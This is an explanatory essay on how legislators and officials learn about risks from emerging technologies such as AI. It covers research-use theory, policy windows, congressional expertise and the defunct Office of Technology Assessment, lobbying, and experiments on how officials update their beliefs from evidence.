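# How Policymakers Learn About Risks From Emerging Technologies, and Whether Telling Them Early Is Worthwhile

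## What it means for a policymaker to learn about a risk

Policy learning about emerging technologies happens when people in government come to understand the dangers a new technology may bring, and revise their views about those dangers or the remedies. Scientists have warned governments about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, climate change and pandemics, and are now warning them about artificial intelligence (AI). Such warnings tend to arrive while experts still disagree, so officials can't look up an accepted answer.

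A legislator might spend half an hour with two researchers who study the same technology. One expects it to become dangerous within five years and puts the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at one in ten. The other expects it to take forty years, if it ever happens, and puts the chance at one in a thousand. Neither can run an experiment that would settle the disagreement before the next election. After the meeting, the legislator votes on a housing bill. Has she learned anything about the risk, and how could anyone tell?

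Policymakers are the elected politicians, appointed officials and civil servants who decide or draft public policy, and the staff who advise them. An emerging technology risk is a possible harm from a technology that is still developing. Much of the evidence therefore consists of forecasts, laboratory results and analogies, with little or no record of accidents. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to whole societies. Early education means informing policymakers about a risk before experts broadly agree on its timing and size. The legislator's half-hour is an example. Telling an official today that burning coal warms the planet would not count, because climate scientists have long agreed on that.

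The AI debate uses some specialized terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Timelines are forecasts of when a technology will reach a given capability. Two researchers may give different timelines for AGI simply because they define it differently, and an official who hears only the dates has no way to know this.

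### Five things a briefing can change

People who brief officials often describe their work as raising awareness. That phrase runs together several changes which can happen separately.

| What may change | The question | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Has the official heard of the risk? | She can describe it without a prompt |
| Belief | Does she think it real? | She gives the same answer in private, and again months later |
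| Priority | Does she rank it high among other problems? | She gives up time, money or a favour for it |
| Capacity | Can she judge proposals about it? | She can explain what a bill would prevent and what it would miss |
| Action | Has she done something? | A vote, a question to a minister, a signature, a budget line |

Officials often skip some of the steps in the table between hearing about a risk and acting on it, so the table does not describe a fixed sequence.

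Suppose a member of parliament meets a campaigner for the first time, hears the case that superintelligence could end in disaster, and signs a public statement before the meeting is over, as legislators have done for the campaign group ControlAI. He has clearly acted, and he is now aware of the risk if he wasn't already. Whether he believes the argument is much less certain. It may have convinced him, or he may have signed because the wording was mild, the visitor was pleasant, and refusing would have required a reason. The signature would look the same either way. It also reveals almost nothing about priority, because signing took him only a minute; a better test would be whether he later used one of his few chances to question a minister to ask about the subject. Nor does it show capacity, since the meeting required none. A count of signatures is therefore a count of actions that took little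 effort. A signature may still matter later, because a politician may find it awkward to drop a claim he has publicly endorsed, and his colleagues can see that he endorsed it. But whether signatures have these effects needs separate evidence.

An official may know that a well-known researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. She is aware of the risk, and she may well believe in it and rank it above every other issue she handles. But the figure does little to help her evaluate a bill that would require companies to report to a regulator before training AI systems above a certain size.

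She needs to know how much the bill would reduce the chance of catastrophe. If *p*₀ is the chance without the bill and *p*₁ is the chance with it, the reduction is *p*₀ − *p*₁. The researcher's 10 per cent is something like *p*₀ (or a blend of the two, if the researcher was already assuming that some regulation would come), and it does not tell her *p*₁. If this researcher thinks the danger will come from small systems, which the bill does not cover, then *p*₁ is also 10 per cent and the bill does not reduce the risk. Suppose a second researcher puts the chance at only 1 per cent, but thinks that all of it comes from very large systems and that the reports would let the regulator halve it. The bill would then cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so the less worried researcher has given her the better reason to vote for it.

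An official who has only the number will probably vote based on its size, whereas an official with capacity would know to ask both researchers where they expect the danger to come from and what the regulator could do with a report.

Policy learning is a lasting change in what policymakers believe about a problem or its remedies, caused by information or experience. By that definition, the signatory may have learned nothing, while the official with the number has learned something about the problem but nothing yet about the remedies. Some political scientists define learning differently. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) defines social learning as a government's deliberate revision of a policy's goals or means in response to experience or new information, and treats the resulting change in policy as the sign that learning has happened. This definition suits historians,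 who can observe policies but not beliefs. It is a strict test for a briefing, because a minister may change her mind and then lose the vote.

### What officials do with research

Briefings usually include some research, and the standard terms for how policymakers use it draw heavily on the work of Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who studied the question for decades. Instrumental use means using research to make a specific decision. Conceptual use means using it to understand a problem differently, perhaps with no decision pending. Symbolic use means using it to defend a position one already holds.

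The American programme D.A.R.E. can illustrate all of these uses of research. Police officers visited elementary schools for an hour a week to teach children how to refuse drugs. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, the class notes of a talk by Weiss, between 60 and 80 per cent of school districts were running the course when evaluators began to report that children who took it were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Weiss's team interviewed officials in four states where researchers had assigned the programme at random and found no effect. A district that cancelled the course after reading such an evaluation would have used the research instrumentally, but at first the districts kept running it. Officials in some of them had never expected an hour a week to change what teenagers did five years later. They valued the course because the children got to know a police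 officer as a person.

About eight years after the first results, many of the districts were cutting back or dropping the course. Weiss interpreted this as conceptual use, the slow spread of an idea, but teenage drug use had also stopped looking like a crisis by then, so the research was not the only cause. A hypothetical example of symbolic use is a school-board member who had always wanted the money for the sports hall and now cited the evaluation at meetings to support that position.

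Weiss thought research reaches policy more often through conceptual use. In a 1977 article, she wrote that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. She explained why in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to programme evaluators. Many decisions are not made at any one moment. Different offices take small steps that close off options until a course of action takes shape, and it looks like a choice only afterwards. Nobody looks for evidence along the way, so people act on what they already know, and research matters only if it is already part of that knowledge.

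She was less hopeful about legislators. In the talk at MIT, she reported that politicians most commonly use research to support a position they already hold, and that slow, conceptual influence, which she called enlightenment, was much rarer in the legislature than in the bureaucracy. These are one scholar's conclusions from interviews, recorded in a student's notes, so they deserve some caution. Still, they are a reason to check, when a politician quotes a statistic, whether the politician held the view before seeing it.

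Researchers can try to measure the uses separately. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues asked staff in the US Congress how much they valued each use (they call the symbolic kind "tactical"). Staff in offices that had received help from researchers valued conceptual use somewhat more than staff in comparison offices did, but the two groups did not differ on instrumental or tactical use. This suggests that outreach can change one kind of use without changing the others, although valuing research is not the same as using it.

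### How far policy moves

Hall classifies the policy changes that result from learning according to their depth, using pensions as an example. A government's goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly. The old-age pension is the instrument it chooses, and the level of the benefit is the instrument's setting.

First-order change alters only the settings of existing policy instruments. In Hall's example, the British Treasury adjusted the budget's fiscal stance each year in the 1970s and 1980s in response to experience and new forecasts. Second-order change introduces new instruments but leaves the goals largely the same, as when Britain adopted "cash limits" to control public spending in 1976. Third-order change replaces the goals as well. Hall's example is Britain's move from Keynesian economics, in which governments managed total demand with employment in mind, to monetarism,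 which put control of the money supply and inflation first.

The same scheme applies to a technology. A government that already requires AI developers to report on their largest systems might lower the size threshold for reporting (a change of setting) or replace reports with licences (a change of instrument). It might also decide that preventing a catastrophe matters more than the economic growth it had been pursuing (a change of goal). People who brief officials about superintelligence are often asking for a change of goal, even when they formally request only a modest report.

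Hall argues that policymakers work within a "policy paradigm", a framework of ideas that determines which goals they consider sensible and even what they see as the problems. Adjusting the settings and instruments of policy does not automatically change the paradigm. A paradigm weakens as events it cannot explain accumulate, and then as policies fail. A catastrophe that has not happened provides neither, which makes it harder for an early warning to change policymakers' goals. Hall also observes that when experts disagree, politicians have to decide whom to regard as authoritative, and they cannot settle this on scientific grounds alone because each camp has its own account of how the world works. The legislator with her two researchers is in roughly this position, since she can't check their forecasts and will end up judging which researcher to trust.

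Hall's scheme is based on one field of policy in one country over two decades. *Policy networks and policy learning* compares his case with British economic policy in the early 1960s and suggests that his definition of third-order change may be too restrictive. The scheme is safer to use as a description of how much policy changed than as a law about how change happens.

### Windows and shocks

An official may believe in a risk, rank it high and understand the remedies, and still find that nothing can be done this year. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises his idea that separate "streams" run through politics at the same time. In the problem stream, people recognise that something needs the government's attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics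 stream includes the party balance, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, making action possible.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that specialists may have to produce a solution before anyone in power is paying attention to the problem, because attention often moves on before there is time to design one from scratch. They add that many windows open, but most close before major change occurs. In Kingdon's framework, the people who try to bring the streams together are called policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that these people invest considerable time, energy and resources in linking a favoured solution to a problem.

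A shock can create an opportunity for policy change. Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined the term more narrowly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists his criteria: the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will draw.

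Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for years when the *Exxon Valdez* spill off Alaska prompted it to pass the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States, by contrast, attract attention but do not often change the law.

The last of Birkland's criteria separates a focusing event from a briefing. A frightening private demonstration might count as a focusing event in Kingdon's loose sense, which includes personal experience, but it does not meet Birkland's definition because the public has not seen it. An official alarmed by the demonstration returns to colleagues and voters who do not share that alarm.

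COVID-19 also fits the definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, argue that the pandemic was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, and that it was not confined to one place. It still dominated Congress's agenda, but when they wrote in 2021, they found little sign that it had produced lessons governments could apply to similar hazards. They warn that even a new law would not have proved that governments had learned, because legislatures often respond to a disaster by giving existing institutions more money without examining whether those institutions work.

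## Where officials get their information about new technologies

The legislator had an advantage over most of her colleagues because she heard the two researchers herself. A claim about a new technology usually passes through several people before it reaches a member of the US Congress, and each person has to shorten it.

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular AI model can help an amateur break into the control system of a water plant. It works in about one attempt in five, and only if the amateur can already program. The researcher writes to the office of a legislator whose committee covers infrastructure. A junior aide takes a half-hour call and writes a paragraph for the legislative director, the senior aide who decides what the office will spend time on. The legislative director passes it to a committee staffer who is planning a hearing. On the morning of the hearing, the legislator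 reads a page of notes in which the claim has become that AI can attack the water supply. Each person honestly and carefully kept what seemed most important, but the success rate and the need for programming skill were lost. Summarizing distorts warnings about emerging technologies more than it distorts most claims, because so much of their content is in the qualifications.

Small staffs make some of this unavoidable. Since 1975, the House of Representatives has limited each member to 18 permanent full-time employees. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) reports that offices had about 15 people each in 2023, about eight of them in Washington. Some of those eight deal with the press or manage the member's schedule. The rest divide up every subject the member may have to vote on, so the aide who takes a researcher's call may also handle farming and veterans' pensions.

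Committee staff can specialise more, but their number in the House fell from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023. Most of the fall happened between 1994 and 1995, when a new Republican majority took over the House. These are Petersen's figures, which are approximate because they come mostly from telephone directories.

The people who remain are busy. Goldschmidt (2024) surveyed 138 senior congressional staff for *State of the Congress 2024*, and 81 per cent said they felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. Only 5 per cent of those invited took part, so the figure is uncertain. It may be too low, since the most overwhelmed staff may well have had no time to respond.

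Aides also seek out information themselves. In the 2026 Transformer article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes staff who come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other instructions. These aides have to find a position, and whoever replies first with something short and usable has a good chance of supplying it.

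### Experts inside government

Congress once had its own office to inform it about new technologies. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often took their expert advice from the scientists who had designed a programme and would spend its budget. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the agency's purpose was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, which is close to a definition of educating policymakers early. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argued that members most wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch.

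Committee chairs requested studies from the Office of Technology Assessment, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. In 23 years the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. At the end it had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* points out that the office had to share its findings with every member of Congress, whereas the Congressional Research Service may give an answer only to the member who asked. Committee members who disagreed could therefore at least argue from the same report.

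The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had promised smaller government, and in 1995 they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. Senator Ernest Hollings tried to save it, but the Senate set his amendment aside by 54 votes to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report from an association of social scientists. Critics had called the office slow, costly and biased, and argued that other agencies already did the same work.

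The later record counts against the argument about duplication. From 2002, Congress directed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to develop its own technology assessments, and the GAO had produced 16 by 2019. The comparison with the old office's 750 documents is rough because many of those were shorter papers, but the GAO had clearly not already been doing the same job.

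The complaint about slowness is harder to dismiss, and it would apply more strongly to AI than it did to most technologies of the 1980s. But such an office can be quick. The German parliament kept its equivalent, and Transformer reports that the German office released a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but does not fully replace the lost office. The Congressional Research Service, which had 543 employees in 2019, answers members' questions on every subject, including technology. GW Today's *Credibility on Capitol Hill* describes an older survey in which 55 per cent of congressional staff named the service among their most valuable sources,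 compared with 39 per cent for academic or issue experts.

In December 2025 Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee that Congress was losing its experts. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, she said that committee staffs were roughly 40 per cent smaller than in 1980. She added that in-house expertise at the Congressional Research Service, the GAO and the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, had shrunk by 45 per cent since the mid-1970s.

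Her committee figure matches Petersen's count for the House. The 45 per cent comes from a 2017 blog post, so it doesn't reflect later changes such as the growth of the GAO's technology team. In Goldschmidt's surveys, the share of senior staff who were very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise inside the legislative branch rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. Access to experts has probably improved slightly over the past five years, but Congress probably still has far fewer of them than it did fifty years ago.

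Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates from 1989 and serves both Houses. It is best known for briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review before publication. The short format suits busy readers but leaves little room to explain why experts disagree.

Government AI safety institutes test AI models themselves, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment mostly gathered and weighed other people's findings. Britain set up its institute in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer reports that Britain has exempted its institute from the usual civil-service pay limits so that it can compete with AI companies for staff. But both institutes belong to the executive, so a legislator who doubts a minister's AI policy has to rely on technical staff who work for the minister.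 Members of Congress were trying to escape the same position when they created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972.

### Experts from outside

An office without enough experts of its own can bring them in through fellowships. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Companies or private donors pay for many of these posts. The Foundation for American Innovation instead runs a fellowship for conservatives that trains mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration.

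Other programmes take the staff to the experts. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs an annual boot camp for congressional aides. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three days of sessions in August, mostly with Stanford academics, on subjects from chips and robotics to healthcare and national security. One of the fifteen numbered sessions was mainly about safety. The speakers at the second evening's dinner included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use and has a commercial interest in the rules on exporting them.

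Companies also brief Congress directly. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on new models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic had withheld one of these models, Mythos Preview, from public release because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. Such a briefing may give officials facts that no university researcher has, but because it is secret, independent experts who don't know what the company said can't correct its errors.

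These companies also employ lobbyists. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on US lobbying last year, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, though the Meta and Google totals cover much besides AI. In a poll of 173 congressional staffers and federal employees reported by *Associations Now* (2019), a magazine for people who run associations, about 80 per cent trusted political information from trade associations, compared with 61 per cent for lobbyists and 59 per cent for individual businesses. A company may therefore do better to send its message through its trade association.

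Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author used these lists to count 530 AI-related meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, about five a week, with 8.7 industry participants for every participant from outside industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all non-industry participants together had 28.

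The authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, the campaign group that asks parliamentarians to sign a statement on superintelligence. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this, and the records are public, so anyone can repeat the count. But deciding which meetings concern AI and who counts as industry takes judgement. A count also leaves out what people discussed, and the authors concede that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The imbalance is large enough that a fair amount of miscounting would not remove it. It shows that companies have far more opportunity to influence ministers, but not that they succeed.

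Officials have recently begun to get information from AI itself. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports on a 2026 survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. Of those surveyed, 27 per cent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025 and about level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, and the most common purpose was background research. An aide with a technical question about a bill may be asking a chatbot made by a company that the bill would regulate. The survey did not test whether the answers officials received were accurate or slanted.

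### The dispute over outside help

Critics say the people who supply this help also steer Congress. They argue that aides who cannot judge a company's technical claims will accept the version that suits the company. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but also a revenue strategy that biases its view of chip sales. Aides' career plans may also influence them. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019, reports that roughly half of those who planned to move to the private sector wanted to become lobbyists.

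Critics make a similar complaint about fellowships' links to the technology industry, and some also object to the donors' ideas. In 2023 the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows in congressional offices that worked on AI. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on speculative catastrophes rather than harms AI was already causing. Horizon denied pursuing a policy agenda.

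Kosar thinks the fellowships do good on the whole, especially if they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government. His complaint is with Congress, which could hire such people itself. The old technology office's last budget would be about $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, told Axios that company briefings help the committee identify risks and ask the right questions. They may, but companies have little reason to suggest questions they would rather not answer.

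Some evidence suggests that officials' sources affect what they believe. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2022) found that senior aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had a more distorted picture of what their constituents wanted. But the aides may have chosen groups they already agreed with, and misjudging voters is different from misjudging a technology. A better test would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that applied but did not get one, much as researchers have done in trials of their own outreach to Congress.

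No one has run that test yet, so the critics have shown that outsiders have the means and motive to steer Congress, but not how often they do. Kosar's proposed remedy would help whatever the result, because an office with its own expert can question a fellow or a company as easily as a campaigner.

### Experts who agree, and parties that trust different experts

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas published an influential account of how experts shape policy through what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence about it, and which values and policies should guide the response. Haas argued that such networks gain influence when officials are uncertain, because officials who cannot foresee the results of their choices may not know which policy serves their own interests. They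 then ask the experts for advice, and sometimes give them jobs. One of his examples was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean from the 1970s. Ecologists and marine scientists advised governments and joined some of the ministries, and the governments where they were strongest did the most to support pollution controls.

Early warnings about AI do not fit this account well. Officials who deal with AI are uncertain enough to meet Haas's condition, but the experts disagree about the problem. Researchers who expect danger within five years and those who expect it in forty may belong to rival networks, each with its own fellows and contacts in Congress, and an official may hear only from the network with better access. Agreement within a network is also weaker evidence than it looks if the network recruits people who already agree.

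Even a united network may persuade only one party. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024), a draft of a study published in *Science* in 2025, matched references in documents from congressional committees and 121 ideological think tanks to a database of 122 million scientific publications. The Journalist's Resource's *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science* reports that, in the published study, committees under Democratic control were 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those under Republican control, and left-leaning think tanks were five times as likely as right-leaning ones. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers were cited by both sides.

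Some of that separation is unavoidable, because a paper cited by only one document cannot be cited by both parties. Furnas and colleagues therefore looked separately at papers with two or more citations, and still found much less overlap than expected by chance. The separation also appeared between documents on the same subject. In one matched pair of think-tank documents on the minimum wage, the left-leaning authors cited several papers on how such laws affect the distribution of income, while the right-leaning authors cited almost only papers on jobs and labour supply. Of the 62 papers cited, the two documents had one in common.

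Weiss would have seen symbolic use of research here, but citation counts cannot establish it, because staff may have hardly read some of the papers they cite and may have read others without citing them. Furnas and colleagues also warn that Republicans may rely on kinds of evidence the study did not capture, and that scientists may do more work on questions that matter to Democrats.

Their survey of nearly 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff and lobbyists, does show a partisan difference in trust. About 96 per cent of the Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 per cent of the Republicans. Sixty-one per cent of the Democrats and 23 per cent of the Republicans chose "very trustworthy" for the National Academies, which Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government on science. An adviser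 who rests a warning about AI on a National Academies report would therefore need a second source for many Republican offices.

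## What experiments show about officials and evidence

An adviser who finds a source the office trusts may get her evidence read. It is harder to find out whether the evidence then changes a belief or a vote, because officials who seek out research differ in other ways from officials who don't. Over the past decade or so, economists and political scientists have addressed this problem with randomised experiments, in which chance decides who receives the information. Officials who receive it should then be otherwise similar, on average, to those who don't, so any later difference in their behaviour is probably due to the information.

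Most of these experiments concern ordinary policies, such as tax letters and benefits for veterans. They show how officials treat good evidence, which early warnings about a new technology rarely come with.

### Offering research to mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian mayors, run through a national confederation of municipalities. Mayors are useful subjects because Brazil has thousands of them and each can make many decisions alone.

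In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, each worked alone on a tablet and guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They then read a description of one real evaluation of such a programme, which gave its location and sample size but not its result. To see the result, officials had to give up some of their tickets in a lottery for a free trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to give up about $36 worth of tickets. Some officials received the result for free, so that the researchers could also observe people who had not been willing to give up enough tickets.

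Brazilian town officials who saw a study's result generally moved their own estimate towards it, though about a quarter did not change their estimate at all. Officials moved further for large studies than for small ones, but the difference was probably smaller than the statistics warranted. They gave studies from the United States and from poorer countries the same weight, which is a little surprising given that they were deciding for their own towns.

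Officials gave these answers within minutes, and some may have typed what they thought the researchers hoped to see. The second experiment avoids both problems because it measured what municipalities did. It covered 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brasília in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described several trials in which such letters had led more people to pay, and handed out a printed summary. Of the mayors invited, 37.9 per cent came.

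Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials, usually in the finance department, whether their municipality sent reminder letters. In the group that had received no invitation, 32 per cent did. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points.

That figure applies to the mayors who attended. The average gain across everyone invited was about 4 points (0.379 × 10), or one extra municipality for every 26 invitations. An organisation planning briefings should probably use the smaller number, since it cannot make officials attend. The mayors who attended were also younger and more often university graduates than those who did not.

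The session may have worked for reasons other than the evidence. Some mayors may have learned only that reminder letters exist, although a third of the municipalities without an invitation already used them. Or spending 45 minutes on tax may have drawn mayors' attention to tax collection. If so, we would expect them to try other remedies too, but Hjort and colleagues found no increase in financial incentives for paying on time, another common policy. They could not rule out that a recommendation from the same people, without the evidence, would have worked as well.

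Still, this is one of the clearest recorded cases of instrumental use. It also meets the definition of policy learning, because the mayors still rated the letters more highly over a year later, as did their tax staff.

### How far a study should move an official

Hjort and colleagues could not say how much the officials should have changed their beliefs, because they had not asked how confident the officials were beforehand. An official who has run a programme for ten years has good reason to change their beliefs less than one who has just heard of it.

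For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) questioned 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, typically programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or worked for aid agencies. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, looked at some invented study results, and then assigned probabilities again.

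The standard for comparison is Bayes' rule, which says how a perfectly consistent person would combine an old belief with new evidence. If both have roughly bell-shaped uncertainty, the rule comes down to a weighted average:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

*k* = prior variance / (prior variance + study variance)

Variance measures uncertainty, and "prior" means before seeing the study. The weight *k* lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the official was less sure beforehand and when the study is more precise.

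Suppose an official expects free school meals to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 4. A study reports a rise of 6 points. If the study's variance is also 4, *k* is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and she should raise her estimate halfway, to 4 points. If the study is small and its variance is 16, *k* is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and she should raise her estimate only to 2.8 points.

Vivalt and Coville suspected that officials pay too little attention to how precise a result is, which they call variance neglect. To measure it, they added a term λ (lambda) to the study's variance:

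*k* = prior variance / (prior variance + study variance + λ)

| How the official treats the study | Her estimate if its variance is 4 | Her estimate if its variance is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly (λ = 0) | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| As noisier than it is (λ = 4) | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| As more precise than it is (λ = −1) | 4.3 | 2.8 |

With λ at 4, the precise study and the noisy one lead her to nearly the same estimate, so precision affects her estimate less than it should. But Vivalt and Coville found a median λ of −0.99, or −0.89 among policymakers alone, which is close to the bottom row. A negative λ means that people trusted the new results too much, and in this example it slightly widens the gap between the two estimates.

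So their evidence that people neglect precision has to come from comparing people who saw narrow margins of error with people who saw wide ones. The two groups reacted more alike than Bayes' rule predicts, but this departure from the rule was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis.

In a follow-up, 877 online workers could buy study results of varying precision to help them win a bonus. A perfectly consistent buyer would have paid about eight times as much for the most precise result as for the least precise. The workers paid about 1.3 times as much when they saw the precision as a margin of error, and 1.8 times as much when they saw it as a sample size. The workers were not officials, but this effect of presentation may help explain why the Brazilian officials, who saw sample sizes, took some account of them.

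Overconfidence is the better-supported finding. Policymakers began with higher expectations of the programmes than researchers did, and were more confident in those expectations, while admitting that they knew less about the subject. Vivalt and Coville also simulated what a typical respondent would believe after reading six studies. The respondent would be 95 per cent sure that the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when the range should be 3.2 points wide. They warn against relying on the exact numbers. The biases of the researchers in the sample were not significantly smaller than those of the policymakers, so an office could not expect to avoid the problem just by hiring researchers.

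### Good news and bad news

Vivalt and Coville also tested for asymmetric optimism, which means changing one's estimate more after good news than after equally surprising bad news. People shown a result 2 points above their own estimate gave the new evidence more weight than people shown one 2 points below. The median person behaved as though each result were 0.23 points better than the one shown, and the median policymaker as though it were 0.52 points better.

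Only 55 per cent of the answers implied a weight between 0 and 1 on the new result. In the rest, respondents moved their estimates away from the result, or moved towards it and overshot. When Vivalt and Coville kept only the answers in the 0 to 1 range, the difference between the weights given to good and bad news was not statistically significant.

Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among the Brazilian officials and found little sign of it. They say their test was imprecise and could have missed a modest bias, so the two results may not conflict. The Brazilians also read real studies of a programme that most of them had no stake in defending, while many people at the workshops had come to plan an evaluation of a programme they ran. Hopeful people may be more common at such workshops. The bias probably exists in some groups of officials, but nobody knows how common it is.

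In both experiments, good news meant that a programme worked better than expected, and neither team asked about dangers. If the bias does extend to dangers, officials would respond too little to a forecast that a catastrophe will come sooner than they expected, and too much to a forecast that it will come later. As a result, they would underestimate the risk without a bill to prevent the catastrophe, and they would also tend to overestimate how much the bill would reduce that risk.

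### Reading the same numbers differently

Politics can distort how people read evidence, even a table of four numbers. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and DfID, then Britain's aid ministry. Some saw the results of a skin cream trial. Others saw the same numbers presented as a study of what happened to the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent when local governments raised the minimum wage.

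The researchers chose numbers that are easy to misread in a hurry. Suppose (these figures are made up) that 300 districts raised the minimum wage, and the poor became richer in 220 of them and poorer in 80. Another 125 districts left the wage alone, and the poor became richer in 105 and poorer in 20. The poor gained in 73 per cent of the districts that raised the wage and in 84 per cent of those that did not, so the study is evidence against raising it. Someone who looked only at the counts might conclude the opposite, because 220 is much more than both 80 and 105.

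Of the staff shown the skin-cream table, 65 per cent read it correctly, compared with 45 per cent of those shown the minimum-wage table, which is worse than chance. Their mistakes also tended to match their political views. When the data showed that a higher wage hurt the poor, people who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than people with neutral views. When the data showed that it helped, people who most favoured unequal incomes as a reward for effort were 7.2 points less likely to do so. Views on inequality made no difference to how staff read the skin-cream table.

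This is confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already thinks. The effect of politics is fairly small compared with the 20-point gap between the two topics, so something else probably contributed to the gap, perhaps the less familiar design of the minimum-wage study. Hjort and colleagues found no confirmation bias among their officials, but they asked about preschool programmes and stated each study's finding directly, so the officials did not have to work it out.

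Banuri and colleagues also described an outbreak expected to infect 12,000 people. One treatment would save 4,000 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Only 22 per cent of the staff recommended the gamble. When the question described the same treatments by the number who would die, 65 per cent recommended it. The staff's job is to advise governments, and many answered at about the time of the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The wording changed their advice about as much as it had changed students' choices in the classic version of the experiment. An official's preference for a cautious or a bold policy on a new technology may therefore depend partly on how the briefing note words the options.

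Discussion may reduce some of these errors. At a retreat for DfID economists, 81 people answered the minimum-wage and outbreak questions alone in the morning, then discussed them in pairs and answered again in the afternoon. Accuracy on the minimum-wage table rose by 12 per cent, though some of that may be due to practice, since everyone had seen the table before. Discussion didn't help with the outbreak question, where the wording affected pairs as much as it had individuals.

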